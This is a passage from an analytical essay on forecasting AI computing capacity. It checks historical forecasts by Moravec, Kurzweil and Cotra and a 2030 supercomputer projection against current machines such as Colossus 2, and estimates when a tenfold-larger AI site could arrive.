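
Construction plans imply a later date for the tenfold machine than the trend does. Epoch AI expects no site to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The 3.7 million H100-equivalents planned at Meta Hyperion for January 2028 would mean growth of 2.2× a year from November 2026. At that rate, the tenfold machine would arrive in October 2029.

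The constant-spending dates show when a buyer with the budget of Colossus 2 could get ten times as much computing. The constant-power date shows when an owner could fit ten times the computing into an existing site without a bigger grid connection.

### Moravec and the $1,000 computer

The roboticist Hans Moravec spent three decades forecasting when computers would match the human brain. His dates depended heavily on how much he expected someone to pay. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts how his forecasts changed.

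| Time of forecast | Assumed machine | Operations per second | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Project on the scale of Apollo, a few billion dollars | 10¹² | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | Supercomputer | 10¹² | About 20 years later |
| Mid-1980s | $10,000 computer | 10¹³ | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | $1,000 computer | 10¹⁴ | About 2030 |

His estimate of the brain's speed rose a hundredfold, but the assumed budget fell by a factor of several million, so the budget accounts for most of the delay. The supercomputer forecast was very accurate about hardware. In June 1997, ASCI Red led the TOP500 list with just over 10¹² operations a second.

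The figure of 10¹⁴ instructions a second comes from comparing the retina with robot vision programs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that matching the retina's detection of edges and motion takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴. He thought the largest supercomputers would pass that level within a decade, but that nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what a person could do. He therefore extrapolated computing per $1,000, which suggested that affordable machines would reach that level in the 2020s.

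The hardware arrived roughly on time. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) lists two graphics cards that gave 5 × 10¹³ and 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000. Its table mislabels these 32-bit speeds as 8-bit, as a commenter pointed out for one of the cards. Both cards exceed Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which Grace (2015) converts to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, though their prices leave out the rest of the computer.

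Moravec's assumption about budgets was wrong. Colossus cost $7 billion and was about two million times as fast as the computer he thought a robot would need. He did foresee that large machines would train the programs and small ones would run them, but he imagined training machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's computer.

Grace questioned the $1,000 threshold eight years before those cards went on sale. A computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million if it runs continuously. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold every four years, as AI Impacts then estimated, raising the threshold 1,000 times makes the date 12 years earlier.

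The choice of price trend can matter even more than the budget. Grace cites a 2008 study in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, enough for one kind of brain emulation. They got 2019 by extrapolating supercomputer prices and 2042 by extrapolating ordinary computer prices. At 2025 prices, $1 million worth of H100s provides 3.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the 2019 date was wrong. If computing per dollar grew by a factor of 1.49 a year from 2025, $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s around 2033.

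### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also used computing per $1,000, but he assumed that its growth would keep speeding up. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, fits this formula to data from the twentieth century:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × 3.40^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11.00)

The formula has the year in an exponent within an exponent, so the growth rate rises, from 1.84× a year in 2005 to 2.14× in 2023. It gives 10¹⁶ calculations a second for 2023, Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain, and 10²⁶ for 2049, his estimate for all human brains together.

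*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) points out that, even according to his own later data, computing per $1,000 in 2023 was about a hundred times lower than he forecast. From the formula's 2005 level, it grew by an average of about 1.5× a year, while his forecast required 2.0×. At 1.49× a year, it would reach the level he forecast for 2023 in about 2035, or in about 2041 at 1.3×.

*Halfway to the Singularity* forecasts only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ by 2045. That seems too pessimistic, since it implies growth of 11–23% a year from 2023.

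*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* instead argued that Kurzweil's trend had continued "essentially unabated" through 2023. But its newest data point, 8 × 10¹³, is also about a hundred times below the formula, a gap that is easy to miss on a chart covering some 20 powers of ten. The post projected an improvement of roughly 1,000× by 2030, or 2.7× a year, but the average AI chip sold has improved much more slowly.

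According to AI Impacts' reconstruction in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil multiplied price-performance, or computing per dollar, by the world's yearly spending on computing, which he expected to reach $1 trillion by 2030. This gave at least 10²⁶ calculations a second of new capacity each year in the early 2030s. Multiplying the two is the right way to forecast a world total, but any error in price-performance carries over to the total unless spending offsets it. AI Impacts also notes that he compared a year's production of computing with the stock of human brains. The difference between a year's production and the stock of computing is small if most computers are only a few years old.

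### Cotra's separate forecasts

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an economic effect comparable to the industrial revolution's. Her "biological anchors" report estimated the computation needed, partly by comparison with the brain, and made separate forecasts of hardware prices, willingness to spend and improvements in algorithms.

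Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending to double every two years until it approached 1% of GDP.

Until spending reaches its ceiling, computation per dollar grows 1.32× a year and spending grows 1.41×, so affordable computation grows about 1.87× a year, with spending contributing more than half of that growth. If GDP means US GDP, about $21 trillion in 2020, and it grows 3% a year, spending reaches the ceiling in the early 2040s. After that, affordable computation grows only 1.36× a year, mostly through cheaper hardware.

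Her hardware forecast was slightly pessimistic. At the October 2025 contract rental price of $1.70 an hour and 40% utilization, an H100 delivered about 8.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, twice her figure. Her price and budget forecasts together imply a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which is within about a factor of four of the roughly 10²⁶ FLOP used to train recent leading models.

Forecasters who answered similar questions two years later forecast spending less accurately. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, compares Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median of $35 million for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. At the October 2025 rental price, that would buy 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than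 a third of what a leading model takes. They also expected spending to double only about every eight years. Hadshar found that some of the tournament's forecasts were already inaccurate by 2023.

Cotra thought her hardware price estimates were the most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she had not consulted the industry's own forecasts. Her larger error was in algorithms, the input she had studied least. Alexander reports that she expected them to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimates 200%. He concludes that her estimates of hardware prices and spending were close, and that the error in algorithms was the biggest reason her central date, around 2050, was too late.

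*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much computation transformative AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. That is a strong objection to the date she forecast for it, but it doesn't affect the test of her hardware and spending forecasts.

### The 2030 projection after 20 months

Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would reach 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, contain $200 billion of hardware and need 9 GW of power. They started from Colossus in March 2025 and applied the growth rates of 2019 to 2025. The same method's projection for twenty months after that starting point can be compared with Colossus 2.

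| | Projected for November 2026 | Colossus 2 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| Power, including cooling (MW) | 950 | 1,040–1,320 |
| Hardware cost | $20 billion | $25–28 billion |

Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic, while the projection uses 16-bit. The count is about the same in either format, because both the H100 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips are twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16. The actual machine has 1.5 million H100-equivalents and the projection gives about 920,000, so the machine is 1.6 times as fast as projected.

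Power figures also need converting, because some include cooling and others don't. Yearly doubling from 300 MW, which included cooling, gives 950 MW. The 1,037 MW at New Carlisle, the largest site by power in Epoch AI's November ranking, excludes cooling, so comparing the two directly makes the projection look more accurate than it was. With cooling, New Carlisle needs about 1,240 MW, or 30% more than projected. The range for Colossus 2 in the table comes from multiplying its 946 MW of IT power by 1.1, the overhead that Pilz and colleagues used for 2025, or by Epoch AI's 1.4.

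The power projection has therefore been slightly low, though the gap is within the error of the site estimates. The speed projection was clearly low. The cost comparison is the weakest of the three because it applies Epoch AI's typical hardware cost per gigawatt to Colossus 2.

Growth could slow considerably from here and the 2030 projection could still hold. Starting from Colossus 2, speed has to grow only about 2.1× a year to reach 2 × 10²² FLOP/s by June 2030, and power about 1.7–1.8× a year to reach 9 GW. Planned sites are ahead of the projection as far as 2028. Pilz and colleagues projected 2 GW for June 2028, and Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin should have about 2.7 GW by then, including cooling. The projection will be harder to meet over the following two years, because the largest site would have to more than triple its power.

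### What a mismatch costs

If computing per dollar for chips grows 1.49× a year, a laboratory with a flat budget will get seven times as much computing in five years. It would expect nearly 400 times as much if it assumed that its computing would grow as fast as the record. A forecaster who applied the 1.49× rate to the largest training runs would underestimate their growth. Epoch AI finds that training computation for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, which compounds to about 3,100× over five years.

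Using the TOP500 to forecast AI computing produces a similar error. The list's record speed has grown 1.36× a year since 2013. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take 7.5 years, compared with 1.9 years on the trend for AI sites.

Mistakes in units also shift forecasts further for slow-growing measures, so those forecasts need more care about number formats and what a price includes. Confusing 8-bit with 16-bit speed makes the starting level wrong by a factor of two, which shifts a forecast by one doubling time. That is seven months for record speed, 1.7 years for price-performance and 2.1 years for energy efficiency.

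### Checking several forecasts against each other

A forecast for one measure has implications for the others that are often easier to check. If the tenfold machine arrived in October 2028, when leading chips would do about 1.9 times as much computing per watt as today, it would need 5.2 times the power of Colossus 2, or 4.9 GW of IT power. The largest site that Epoch AI expects in 2028 will have 2.3 GW, so October 2028 looks too early unless a company starts building a much larger site very soon.

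Cost provides another check. At Epoch AI's typical $44 billion per gigawatt, Colossus 2 would have cost about $42 billion. If price-performance grows 1.3× a year, the rate for leading chips, the larger machine would cost $250 billion, or $51 billion per gigawatt. Growth of 1.49× a year would give about $190 billion, or $39 billion per gigawatt. That is less believable because it implies a fall in dollars per watt, while recent Nvidia generations point to a rise.

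Pilz and colleagues checked their own projection this way. Its two million chips would be 1–27% of world production in 2030, and companies were already announcing investments similar in size to the $200 billion for hardware and $90 billion for buildings. Only the 9 GW of power had no industrial precedent, a problem that extrapolating speed alone would not have revealed. They therefore expected developers to spread training over several sites.

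Agreement between forecasts is most useful when the data are independent. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49× annual growth in computing per dollar gives 5.2×, close to the 5× Epoch AI reports for training computation. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the series cover different periods and may share some price data.

Combining several forecasts can also make the result look more certain than it is. Alexander notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. He quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who blamed this overconfidence on using single values instead of ranges for price trends and algorithmic progress.

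For the tenfold machine, a reasonable range for growth in price-performance is 1.3× to 1.49× a year. Spending on the largest site might grow by between 1.4× a year, Cotra's rate for training runs, and 2.2×, the rate needed to sustain the record trend if price-performance grows 1.49× a year. These ranges give an arrival date between October 2028 and September 2030.
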